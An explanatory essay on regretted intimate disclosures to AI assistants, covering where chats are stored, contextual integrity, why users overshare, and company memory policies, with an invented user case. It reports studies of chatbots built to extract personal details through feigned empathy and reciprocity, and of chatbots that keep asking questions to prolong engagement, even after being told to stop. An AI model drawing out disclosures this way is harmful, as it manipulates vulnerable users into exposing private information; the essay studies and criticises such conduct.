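# How AI Assistants Should Handle Intimate Disclosures That Users Later Regret

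## What is a regretted disclosure, and where does it go?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose chat programs. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. People use these programs for code, recipes and tax questions, and also to discuss their marriages, their drinking and their opinion of themselves. An intimate disclosure is something personal and sensitive that a user tells an assistant, such as a confession, a trauma or a shameful feeling. It is a regretted disclosure if the user later wishes she had never made it, or that nobody had kept or used it.

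*What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 146 adults in the United States about times they had told an assistant something and later wished it would forget. The researchers sorted the 179 resulting incidents into 15 categories by the kind of information involved. Some categories match what European law calls special category data, which it protects more strictly and which includes data on health, sex life and religion. Others, such as loneliness and shame, low self-esteem, or a quarrel with a coworker, fall outside the usual legal lists. Even within one topic, a user may be happy for an assistant to know some facts but not others, for example that she works in tech but not that she is looking for another job. The survey cannot show how common such regret is, because the researchers recruited only people who had felt it. It probably also misses people who didn't notice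 that their disclosures had affected later answers.

An invented case combines several of these categories. At 2 a.m., a woman named Ruth tells an assistant that she is having an affair, that she has started drinking again after two years sober, and that she despises herself. She asks what she should do. The assistant gives advice, and they talk for half an hour. The next morning, she wishes she had written none of it. A week later, she opens a new chat with the same assistant and asks for help with a job application.

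### Saying it, its being kept, its being used

Ruth's regret the next morning could be about any of three things. She may regret saying it, because typing the words turned a private fact into an admission. She may be content to have said it, perhaps because the advice was good, but regret that a record exists. Or she may not mind much that a company has a record on its servers, but dread the disclosure coming up again, in front of her or someone else.

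Some of the people Xu and colleagues surveyed worried about later reuse, while others disliked that the information still existed at all. One described it as a permanent "digital file". In a follow-up study with 15 people, one participant compared some emotional disclosures to diary entries, which were fine to share in the moment, but they didn't want the AI to refer to them later. The survey offers less evidence about regret at having spoken at all, since its question was about forgetting.

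Each kind of regret needs a different remedy. If she regrets that a record exists, deleting the information wherever it is stored addresses that. If she worries about how the information will be used, the assistant can relieve part of that worry by never bringing up the affair again. Neither remedy changes the fact that she said it. If she regrets that, the assistant can only affect what it draws out of her beforehand and how it treats her afterwards.

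Many people in the survey gave personal details because they wanted relationship advice, mental-health support or legal guidance, and could not have got useful help without them, so we shouldn't assume that Ruth should have kept quiet. We can ask the assistant and the company not to request, save, mention or pass on more intimate information than the user's present purpose requires. To help Ruth at 2 a.m., the assistant needs to know about the affair and the relapse, but a week later it needs only her work history.

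### The path of the words

The language model keeps nothing between one reply and the next. As *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) explains, the application has to resend the whole conversation for each reply. The text it sends, called the context, contains the company's instructions, the messages so far and the newest message. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) adds that, for any message, one can list the replies that had it in their context. In a chat of eight alternating messages, with every earlier message resent, the user's first message is in the context for all four replies, which are messages two, four, six and eight. Ruth's opening confession is therefore in the context for every answer she gets that night, and some of those answers will repeat it. Erasing only her first message would leave those repetitions in the conversation.

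The application stores the exchange as a transcript, which Ruth sees in her chat history. Anyone who can open her account can read it, including a partner who borrows her laptop.

Memory is a separate thing: information drawn from past conversations and made available to the assistant in later ones. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe the simplest common design, which has three steps. Software extracts statements about the user from a conversation, either after each message or at the end of the session. It stores them as short pieces of text. When the user starts a new chat, it places those pieces in front of the model together with her new request. In symbols, the store is a set of statements M = {m₁, …, mₙ}, the request is q, and the model receives

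p = [M ∥ q],

where ∥ means joining one text to the other. The model then generates its answer from p in the ordinary way. No learning has taken place. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a guide from the law firm ZwillGen, compare the process to handing the model its notes again and again.

The system writes the notes in its own words. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT histories donated by users. A tool called "bio" had written the notes in these histories, and some contained health information. One note records that the user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions." A note about Ruth might read "User has relapsed into drinking", leaving out the hour, her two sober years and the question she was asking. The notes can also be wrong. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a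 gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who likes sponge cake, and a system that concludes the user no longer has the allergy. If Ruth had been asking on behalf of her sister, a similar mistake could have recorded the drinking problem as Ruth's.

Current products vary on this design. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and the summary it shows the user may leave some of this out. Ruth could therefore find no mention of the affair in her summary, yet the assistant could still use the 2 a.m. chat in a later answer. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes short topic files that Claude writes during the conversation, leaving out health, beliefs and similar subjects unless the user chooses otherwise. This is a memory gate, a check that decides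 whether information may enter memory. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns users that Gemini may personalise its answers with sensitive information from their chats.

Suppose the relapse did enter memory. When Ruth asks for help with her application, the model reads the note about drinking along with the job advertisement. It might suggest a less demanding job without giving a reason, or describe a career gap as "health-related". Pulipaka and colleagues use the term cross-domain leakage for cases like this, where a stored fact from one area of life wrongly shapes an answer about another. They do not count cases where the fact is relevant, as it would be if Ruth wanted to explain months spent in treatment.

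A disclosure can harm a user even if the chatbot never repeats it. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical cancer survivor who tells a chbatbot she fears the disease will return. The law entitles her not to declare the old diagnosis to an insurer. The chatbot later helps her with an insurance form and drafts answers that leave out the cancer but mention regular hospital follow-ups. The insurer's software rates her a higher risk.

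Companies also hold copies that Ruth never sees, beyond the transcript and the memory. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* both allow for a delay between a chat disappearing from the user's screen and its removal from company systems, and both make exceptions for legal obligations. Backups can add to the delay, by up to 30 days for a deleted file under OpenAI's guidance for business workspaces. OpenAI also permits authorised staff and contractors to read some chats when they investigate abuse, answer support requests, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models.

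Training is the most distant place a disclosure can go. A chat does not change the model as it happens, but the company may later use the transcript to help train a new one. KC and colleagues stress that this differs from a memory feature, which a user can open to remove an entry. A model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, contain no separate record to remove. But models sometimes memorise passages word for word, including rare or unique ones, so Ruth's story could be memorised even though it appeared only once.

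| Where | What sits there | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The conversation so far | One reply at a time, then re-sent |
| Transcript | Both sides, word for word | OpenAI: until the user deletes it. Google: 18 months unless she changes the setting |
| Memory | Statements, a summary or topic files | Until someone edits or deletes them. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days |
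| Company systems after the user deletes a chat | The transcript | OpenAI and Anthropic: up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Chats that human reviewers have read | The chat, detached from the account | Google: up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity |
| Chats flagged for breaking usage rules | The chat and its safety scores | Anthropic: up to two years for the chat, seven for the scores |
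| Training data | Chats without identifying details | Anthropic: up to five years, if the user allows training |
| A trained model | Patterns, sometimes memorised passages | The life of the model |

A court can override these periods. In 2025, during a lawsuit by The New York Times and others, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI's chief operating officer reported in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) that this duty ended on 26 September. The company still kept a limited set of data from April to September, accessible only to a small legal and security team, so a user who deleted a confession that June could not be sure it was gone.

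### Contextual integrity

Ruth chose to reveal the affair, so the fact that it was a secret doesn't explain what is wrong with all these copies. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gives a better account of what can go wrong. Her theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, does not object to information flow itself. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor loses no privacy, while a priest who repeats a confession violates the privacy of the person who confessed.

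Comparing a flow with a norm requires specifying five parameters. At 2 a.m. the sender is Ruth. She is also a subject, as are her partner and her lover, who sent nothing. The recipient is the assistant, acting as an adviser on her private life. The type of information is her love life, her drinking and her self-contempt. The terms of transmission, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle, are roughly "in confidence, so that you can advise me". If the cover letter then hints at a health problem, the recipient has become an employer and those terms no longer hold, so the flow breaks the norm under any interpretation.

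If the assistant only alludes to the drinking while helping Ruth with the letter, it is harder to say what has happened, because the words have gone from Ruth to the assistant and back to Ruth. Nissenbaum reports a proposal by the computer scientist Anupam Datta to add a sixth parameter, use, and writes that she is increasingly persuaded. But her five parameters may already be enough, because she defines recipients by their social role. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) also argues that a context is a social domain, such as health or work, and rejects the idea that each technical platform is its own context. On that view, a single chat window can hold several contexts, and information can cross between them without leaving the application. KC and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a health detail that appears in an email to a colleague, even when the user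 had switched memory on.

The company also receives the disclosure, and users seem to have thought less about that. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of how people talk to assistants about disability, participants explained in depth what the assistant should do with what they told it, but had less to say about what the platform behind it should do.

The theory is weak here because nobody has yet settled what kind of setting a late-night chat with an assistant is. One participant in the follow-up study by Xu and colleagues called AI "a stranger, except it knows everything", while another wanted an assistant that would get to know them a little. Nissenbaum normally gives established norms the benefit of the doubt, but she accepts that some practices have no clear precedent. In those cases she would map the flow of information, then judge it by the interests of the people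 affected, by ethical and political values, and by the purpose of the setting. She illustrates purpose with medicine, where patients who fear that their records will be shared may lie to their doctors or stay away. Similarly, if Ruth expects the relapse to carry over into every later chat, she may leave it out the next time she asks for help, when it could matter most.

### Five decisions

Ruth's case calls for five decisions that can go different ways. The first is what to ask. At 2 a.m. the assistant might reasonably ask whether she is safe, but it has much less need to know her lover's name. The second is what to save, which the company usually settles when it builds the memory gate, long before Ruth types anything. The third is what to mention. A week later, the assistant either leaves the relapse alone or resurfaces it, that is, mentions it or visibly relies on it. The fourth is what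 to delete, which becomes pressing once Ruth makes a retraction, such as "forget I said that". The company may respond with deletion, or with suppression, which keeps the information but instructs the assistant not to use it. The fifth is what to pass on to others, such as reviewers, courts or the employer who reads the letter. A contractor could read the transcript even if the assistant is tactful about the affair in every later chat.

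## Why do people tell assistants things they later regret?

Ruth wrote her confession late at night, ashamed of herself and drinking again. Some people in the survey by Xu and colleagues describe saying more than they had meant to while distressed, short of sleep or drunk. The paper cites only four such incidents out of 179, so this is one explanation among several.

The researchers collected these accounts by adapting the critical incident technique, which asks people to describe a specific event instead of giving their general views. Yang Wang and colleagues had used it in 2011 to study Facebook posts that people regretted. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each went through a checklist of common uses of assistants to jog their memory, then described up to three incidents. For each incident, they said what they were using the assistant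 for, what sort of information they gave it, what they expected it to do with that information, and when and why they changed their minds. The researchers asked them not to repeat the sensitive words. The survey took six minutes on average, so the accounts are brief.

Three researchers separately read the same 30 incidents and agreed on 14 categories. Two of them added a fifteenth, stigmatised activities, while working through the rest, and responses from another 50 people produced no new categories. When those two independently coded the incidents using the finished list, their agreement was 0.83 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

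| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Identifying information | Names, addresses, account details |
| Health | Diagnoses, medication, therapy |
| Finances | Debt, income, quarrels over money |
| Legal and administrative proceedings | Custody, immigration, police matters |
| Career | A job search, poor performance |
| Body and sex | Fertility, sexual curiosity |
| Romantic relationships | Cheating, jealousy, doubts about a partner |
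| Family and close relations | Private facts about children or parents |
| Risky relationships with others | Conflict with a friend or coworker |
| Emotional vulnerability | Shame, loneliness, despair |
| Negative self-image | Feeling unattractive or incompetent |
| Adverse events and trauma | Abuse, bereavement, eviction |
| Stigmatised activities | Drug use, addiction, recovery |
| Cultural and ethnic background | Ancestry, migration |
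| Beliefs | Religion, politics |

Ruth's incident would fall into at least four categories: romantic relationships, stigmatised activities, emotional vulnerability and negative self-image. The usual legal lists leave out negative self-image, but it could be the part she would least like to see again.

Xu and colleagues rightly decline to rank the categories by how often they came up. They recruited only people who regretted telling an assistant something, and they let some participants report three incidents while others reported one. To find out how common regret is, researchers would have to survey a cross-section of users, including those who confided in an assistant and were glad of it.

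Some people said they had not thought about whether their messages would be stored. Others knowingly shared something private because they needed the help. Regret can therefore follow a lapse of judgement at a bad moment or a sensible decision by someone who didn't know what would happen to their words afterwards. It can also persist after the chats are deleted. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about harms from AI, quotes a user who had done nothing illegal and had erased every chat and closed the account, but was still "terrified I'll be flagged by the police or my chats will be leaked".

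### What draws a disclosure out

Unlike a Facebook post, a chat with an assistant has no readers that the user can see, and people have long found it easier to disclose things that way. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing whatever the user typed. People who tried it felt that it truly understood them and asked for time alone with it (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025, *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*). *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) summarises later experiments in which people who believed they were dealing with a computer reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and put less effort into managing the impression they made.

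Users of today's chatbots give much the same reason. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support and collected four weeks of diaries from eight of them. One participant felt judged by real people, even when they weren't judging, but not by a chatbot. A user of Replika, a companion app, told Chiu and Foote (2026) that there was "no risk at all" of her chatbot telling somebody.

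People who confide in a chatbot avoid gossip among friends, but the company that runs it may keep the conversation. Chiu and Foote borrow a distinction between horizontal privacy, which concerns other people, and vertical privacy, which concerns institutions. On a social network the two are separate, because a friend reads the message and the platform carries it. A chatbot is both confidant and platform, so users relieved to escape other people's judgement can overlook their exposure to the company. The Reddit users in *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025) preferred ChatGPT because it kept their troubles from people they knew, and then worried about what the company could see. In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), one participant described shopping recommendations that echoed her recent chats with her AI partner.

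Not everyone finds it easier to confide in a machine. Alsaad and colleagues asked 373 people to imagine a mental-health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" One group imagined a doctor in the room. Another saw the exchange on a phone screen with a doctor's name and icon, and a third saw the same exchange with a chatbot. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with the doctor in the room, 4.23 with the doctor online and 3.85 with the chatbot. The gap between the chatbot and the doctor in the room was clear, but the gap between the chatbot and the online doctor could have been chance. The online comparison is also weak because people in the online-doctor group mostly agreed, when asked, that they had been chatting with a machine (5.12 on a seven-point scale, against 5.92 in the chatbot group). People may also respond differently in a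 real consultation than they imagine they would. The experiment still gives some reason to think that people would rather tell a doctor who is in front of them, though Ruth doesn't have that option at 2 a.m.

A sympathetic reply encourages people to go on. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathetic. At least three quarters said that they shared more when they perceived empathy, and some of them had talked about grief or trauma. Most thought that a chatbot could neither share their feelings nor care about them, but they responded to its non-judgemental wording and apparent understanding, as when a reply named a reason for their mood that they hadn't mentioned. A reminder that "I am only an AI" would probably do little, since most of these people already believed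 it. A few mistakenly assumed that the makers of an empathetic chatbot would also take better care of their data. The interviews rely on people's own accounts and can't show how much more they disclosed.

Follow-up questions have a similar effect. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) tested chatbots as interviewers, and 33 participants said that the conversational format and follow-up questions helped them answer. One said the chatbot had made them "much more thorough than I normally would have been". Surveys aim for thorough answers, but a user talking about an affair may reveal more than they planned to. Vecchione and colleagues' participants noticed that their chats kept ending in questions, and when one told the chatbot to stop asking, it still produced another reply.

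People tend to confide in those who confide in them, and a chatbot can prompt the same response although it has nothing to confide. Cao and colleagues cite experiments in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 502 people, in which chatbots instructed to seek personal details obtained more of them than an ordinary chatbot did. They obtained the most when they offered empathy and reciprocity, with little added sense of risk among users. Because people were assigned to chatbots at random, the difference can't be explained by talkative people choosing the friendlier one. The researchers built these chatbots to extract information, which ordinary assistants are not meant to do, but a warm manner is common in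 ordinary assistants too.

People also disclose more gradually, as they become familiar with an assistant. Chiu and Foote interviewed 15 people about companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and many described telling the chatbot more as the weeks passed. One said it was easy to "overshare, especially by mistake". Many said they were more guarded with general-purpose assistants, and one called ChatGPT "the very intelligent box that I put information into". That difference may be shrinking. Most of Vecchione and colleagues' participants came to a general-purpose chatbot for work, study or planning and drifted into intimate subjects, often without noticing. One realised only when a conversation had upset her and she wondered why. A chatbot's memory can speed up this shift. One person Cao and colleagues interviewed, whose father had died, took the chatbot's recall of earlier conversations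 about her grief as a sign that it understood her.

People also confide in strangers they will never meet again, which psychologists call the "stranger on the train" effect. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) compared confiding in a stranger with confiding in a companion. Participants talked to a chatbot on two days, once about loneliness and once about hobbies. The chatbot introduced itself to half of them as a stranger who would not remember the conversation, and to the rest as a companion who would. When loneliness came first, people were more comfortable with the stranger. When hobbies came first, there was no such difference, and people enjoyed the companion more. An assistant with memory can have both kinds of appeal. Ruth may open up because it doesn't know anyone in her life, and keep confiding on later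 nights because it remembers her.

### What people gain

Many people who confide in a chatbot would otherwise tell nobody. Several participants in the study by Vecchione and colleagues had no reliable insurance, faced months-long waiting lists or had stopped therapy because of its cost. One couldn't afford even a reduced rate from an online therapy service. Others had friends they could have called but didn't want to be the friend who always has problems. They valued a chatbot that answered at once, cost little, didn't judge them and helped them put their feelings into words. One said that getting things out this way had made life much less lonely.

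This has some support beyond their own accounts. Cox and colleagues note that mental-health experts often recommend self-disclosure because it can reduce stress and help people reflect. They also cite work suggesting that disclosing to a chatbot may help as much as disclosing to a person. A chatbot's sympathetic manner can also help. One man who asked a chatbot how to handle his father's death told Cao and colleagues that a reply without empathy would probably have upset him more.

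Some people want to keep a record of their conversations. Several of the AI companion users who spoke to Chiu and Foote worried more about the platform losing their chats than about it holding too much data, so they might regret the deletion of a chat more than what they disclosed in it.

Some of the accounts are negative. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants said that a chatbot's continued questions "really made me spiral worse", and that talking to a human therapist later resolved the matter. Another wished she had a person to talk to instead. Since the researchers recruited people who were already using chatbots for support every week, the study leaves out those who tried it once and disliked it. Even so, a policy that aimed only to reduce regretted disclosures would be bad, because the easiest way to meet it would be to send people like Ruth away.

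### Asking for no more than the help requires

An assistant could instead let Ruth say what she likes without pressing her for more. One norm would be that it asks only for what it needs to help her. A workable test is whether a different answer would change the reply. Asking how much she has been drinking passes this test. Asking how the affair started may help her decide whether to end it, but it adds nothing if she has asked how to get through the next day sober.

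The best reason to put this duty on the assistant is that users are poorly placed to protect themselves. Participants in the trial by Zhan and colleagues disclosed more without feeling much more at risk. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the United Kingdom who used chatbots at least monthly. Respondents were generally reluctant to share sensitive information but found it hard to hold back, partly because leaving things out made the answers less useful. Ruth was tired and ashamed when she typed, while the company had months to decide how its assistant should reply.

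Companies also have a reason to let their assistants keep asking questions. Smith and colleagues report that Microsoft evaluates XiaoIce, its companion chatbot, by the number of conversational turns in a session, which rose from five in the first generation to 23 in the sixth. Ending every reply with a question is an obvious way to raise this number, whether or not the question is needed.

The norm allows an assistant to ask questions whose answers would shape its advice. This meets the objection that good help often starts with curiosity. A friend who never asked Ruth anything would seem cold, and an assistant that knew nothing of her situation could offer only advice she might read in a leaflet. One of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed wanted a chatbot, before suggesting anything, to ask what had happened and why he felt as he did. The norm would allow both questions.

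It is harder to apply when someone wants to talk rather than get advice. If talking itself helps, any question that keeps the person talking seems to qualify. Cao and colleagues observe that acknowledging someone's feelings may need less personal detail than giving tailored advice. An assistant can tell Ruth that two sober years were a real achievement and that a relapse is painful, without asking for the story behind it. She can still tell the story if she wants to.

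If an assistant fails to ask a question it needed to ask, it can ask in its next reply, but Ruth can't take back an answer to a question that wasn't needed. The norm of asking only what is needed to help therefore seems sound, except when someone's life may be in danger. Then a question about safety may be worth asking even if it turns out to be unnecessary. The norm should also cover more than questions. A chatbot can draw out as much by making up a secret of its own to share, or by promising that "this stays between us" when a company is storing the transcript, and it doesn't need to do either to help anyone.

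### Warning people before they disclose

The other norm is that the assistant should warn users before they say anything sensitive, because people can't weigh a risk they don't know about. Some of Xu and colleagues' respondents had never thought about whether their chats were stored, and many of Malki and colleagues' respondents misunderstood what deleting a chat or opting out of training does. An early warning would also help because, although ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer a temporary or incognito chat that stays out of memory, Xu and colleagues point out that users have to choose it at the start, so it is too late for Ruth once she realises she would have wanted one.

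But a warning may frighten off the people who most need help. Someone who expects to be judged could take a privacy notice as a polite refusal. Ruth might read it, close the laptop and tell nobody. That harm would be hard to detect, because a survey of regretted disclosures leaves out people who never disclosed anything.

Studies of privacy prompts provide only limited evidence for this worry and for how to address it. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built an imitation of ChatGPT that showed a panel when a user tried to send a message containing details such as a name, address or phone number. The panel offered to remove the detail, replace it with a false one or make it vaguer, but the user could still send the message unchanged. Ten computer science students tried the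 chatbot without the panel and then with it, and they generally found the interruption helpful. Before the study, three of them could describe ways of masking details in a message. At least a week afterwards, all ten could.

But the students were drafting emails and searching contracts with material that the researchers had supplied. A chatbot can write an email with a placeholder for the phone number, but it can't advise Ruth about the affair unless she mentions it. One student had said before the study that she told ChatGPT insecurities and fears she would find hard to share even with a close friend. The panel did not check for such disclosures, and none of the students brought up confiding in chatbots afterwards.

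The experiment by Cox and colleagues comes closer, since it asked people about loneliness. If a promise to forget makes people more comfortable, a reminder that the assistant remembers could make them less comfortable. This is an inference, because the researchers tested a reassurance, not a warning, and measured how people felt about disclosing. Such a reassurance may also be worth little. The researchers logged what participants typed, even to the chatbot that said it wouldn't remember, although they did not read the messages.

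Other evidence suggests a warning might change very little. Many of Vecchione and colleagues' participants understood the privacy risks but carried on because they had nowhere better to go. Most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed took no steps to protect themselves. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 7% had opted out of letting companies train models on their chats. If people read a warning and continue as before, it would neither deter them from talking nor protect them, and would mainly let the company say it had told them.

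None of these studies tested a warning on someone who was about to confess something, so the chilling effect is plausible but unproven. That supports a mild form of the norm. A notice should be short and accurate, appear before the user sends the first message, and include a way to act on it. Ruth might see a line beside the text box saying that the assistant may use this chat in later ones, with a button to prevent that. The notice shouldn't delay the reply, reappear with every message, or be shown to someone who has just said she is in danger. A company could check whether even this discourages people by showing the line to a random half of its users and comparing how many in each half go on to write.

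## Should an assistant save intimate disclosures in memory?

If Ruth ignores a notice beside the text box, whether the assistant saves her relapse in memory depends on the company's rules. The best evidence on what an assistant saves in practice comes from Dash and colleagues, who examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about its users. Eighty people, mostly from Europe and the United States, requested copies of their ChatGPT data, as European law entitles them to do, and gave them to the researchers. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations with it.

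These histories show each time ChatGPT called its note-saving tool, so the researchers could find every note and the user's message just before it. Sixty-five of the 80 people had at least one note. The researchers then searched the messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "forget". They found such phrases in 84 messages, or 4%, so ChatGPT had apparently created the other 96% of notes without a request. The search may have missed some requests, because the phrases the paper lists are in English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. Some users may have been happy with notes they hadn't asked for. Since September 2024, ChatGPT has told users when it updates a memory, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024).

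The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the legal definitions of personal data and had it label every note. The model labelled 28% of the notes as containing personal data and 7% as containing special category data, most often about health. More than half of the participants had at least one note with special category data. These figures are rough, because when two of the researchers labelled 100 notes by hand, their labels matched each other's 88% of the time but the model's only 74% of the time. The 7% figure is less certain than the 28%, since a few mislabelled notes in every hundred could double or halve it.

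The model also found psychological content in 52% of the notes, and it agreed with the human labellers on this 93% of the time. But the category is broad. Nearly three quarters of these notes recorded a desire, which could be as mild as a preference. Only 14% of them, or about 7% of all notes, recorded an emotion, including one about a user who felt lonely despite having friends and family. A note about Ruth's self-contempt would belong in this group.

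Dash and colleagues propose stepping in before the user sends a message. Their tool, Attribution Shield, predicts the note ChatGPT might write about the user and suggests a rewording that reveals less about them. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They tested the rewriting on about 36 queries, using two ways of preparing the model. GPT-4o rated 94% of the rewritten queries as less revealing with one method and 100% with the other, and two of the researchers thought roughly nine in ten still got a useful answer. However, they picked queries they could test without replaying an earlier conversation. Ruth's messages built on one another for half an hour. She wanted to talk about her own night, and a general question about relapse would have got her only general advice.

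### What the companies say they save

OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and said it was taking steps to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user asked. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had also designed the feature not to save passwords or passport numbers. In April 2025, OpenAI extended memory so that ChatGPT could use all of a user's past conversations as well as its saved notes.

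By October 2026, an OpenAI help page warned that "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT" and advised people to use a temporary chat for anything they didn't want remembered. Yet *Your Year with ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for a feature that reviews a user's 2025 chats, still gives the older assurance that ChatGPT is trained not to remember health details without being asked. Both statements could be true, because training can make this rarer without preventing it, and ChatGPT can draw on an old chat without having saved a note about it. But the notes that Dash and colleagues found suggest that users should rely on the warning.

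In August 2026, Anthropic reduced what Claude saves to memory. By default, Claude now leaves out health, race, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and "other similar areas". Users can switch these topics on, and according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, they then see a notice each time Claude saves something sensitive. If they switch the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has saved. Claude never saves criminal history, immigration status, or government ID and financial account numbers, even on request.

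Ruth's drinking would probably count as health, but Anthropic's published list doesn't mention affairs or self-contempt, so it is unclear whether Claude would save those. On paid plans, Claude can also find disclosures it didn't save to memory by searching past chats, including those in which the user had turned memory off. Only incognito chats are kept out of both memory and search.

Google restricts how Gemini uses sensitive information. Its warning about such information applies whenever the Memory setting is on, but Woodward (2026) promises in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini will try not to volunteer guesses about matters such as a user's health, and will discuss them only if she raises them. Under this rule, Gemini could have access to information about the relapse but would be meant not to bring it up first.

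Meta's rules are less clear. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) describes how Meta AI began to remember "certain details" from one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta explains on a later help page that its assistant may save relevant details automatically and shows the words "Memory updated" when it does. Users may have to ask explicitly for it to remember some topics, but the page doesn't list them, so Ruth could not tell in advance whether drinking was one.

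### Four policies

These products combine four simpler policies. The table shows what each one would do with Ruth's relapse.

| Policy | What happens to the relapse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Save by default | It enters memory, and stays there unless Ruth finds and removes it | She may never look |
| Save only on request | It stays out unless she says "remember this" | The assistant forgets useful facts that nobody thought to flag |
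| Exclude sensitive categories | It stays out, while her taste for short cover letters goes in | The company decides what is sensitive |
| Let the user set standing rules | It depends on what she chose beforehand | She has to choose well, and the software has to recognise the disclosure |

OpenAI's policy is closest to the first approach. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a feature of the second kind, in which users type in facts they want Gemini to keep, such as that they don't own a car. Anthropic follows the third approach and lets users opt out of it as a whole.

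The best argument for saving intimate disclosures is that it can spare people from telling a painful story again and again. If a woman whose father abused her asks for help planning a family wedding, an assistant with no memory may suggest seating her beside him. To get better advice, she has to explain the abuse, then explain it again when she opens a new chat next month. Anthropic offers its opt-in setting for the topics "you're tired of re-explaining".

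Forgetting can also make advice worse. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reports that a user named Wadsworth Kaplan asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four, and ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results the user had uploaded earlier. The nurse agreed. This is one anecdote, and it involves a medical file rather than a confession, but memory could improve the advice Ruth gets in a similar way. If she asks for something to help her sleep, the assistant needs to know that she has been drinking.

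Xu and colleagues counter that a fact can be necessary for one answer without being worth keeping for the next. Their argument is strongest for feelings, which change faster than facts. A note such as "User despises herself" may be true at 2 a.m. and false by lunch, but it would stay in memory. Relationships change too, and Woodward concedes that Gemini may struggle with events such as divorces. If Ruth ends the affair and never mentions it again, the assistant won't learn from her later chats that its note is out of date.

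Some notes are wrong from the start. Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o label how well each user's history supported ChatGPT's notes. It labelled 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, although some of the unsupported notes may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. ChatGPT recorded that one user liked Nirvana when the user had only asked for similar bands, but a wrong guess about someone's drinking would matter more.

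### How FENCE applies a user's rules

Xu and colleagues built a memory gate called FENCE to try out the fourth policy. Its menu lists the 15 categories from their survey, each with an icon and a short example. All 15 are switched on when someone first opens the program, and she can switch off any she wants the assistant to remember. A second screen explains how the program treats a protected chat.

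After that, FENCE works without her. When she sends a message, a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, decides which categories it falls under. The program compares these with her choices. If D is the set of categories detected in the chat and P is the set she has protected, the chat stays out of memory whenever

D ∩ P ≠ ∅,

that is, whenever the two sets share at least one category. Ruth's confession falls under four categories, one of which is romance. Suppose that she had switched off protection for romance because she wanted advice about her marriage to carry over. The chat would still stay out of memory, because the other three categories match.

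A matching chat starts in the vanishing state. The program keeps it out of memory and, after a countdown, removes it from the chat list and deletes it from its own database. The countdown lasts 24 hours unless the user extends it to three days or a week. A banner above the text box lists the detected categories and lets the user relax the protection. In the protected state, the chat stays in the user's history but out of memory. In the normal state, the program treats it like any other chat.

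The gate doesn't weaken the answer Ruth gets that night, because the model still receives everything in the current conversation. It also doesn't hide anything from the company that runs the model. FENCE sends the conversation to Google's Gemini to generate the reply, and Xu and colleagues exclude training, staff access and data breaches from the problem they set out to solve.

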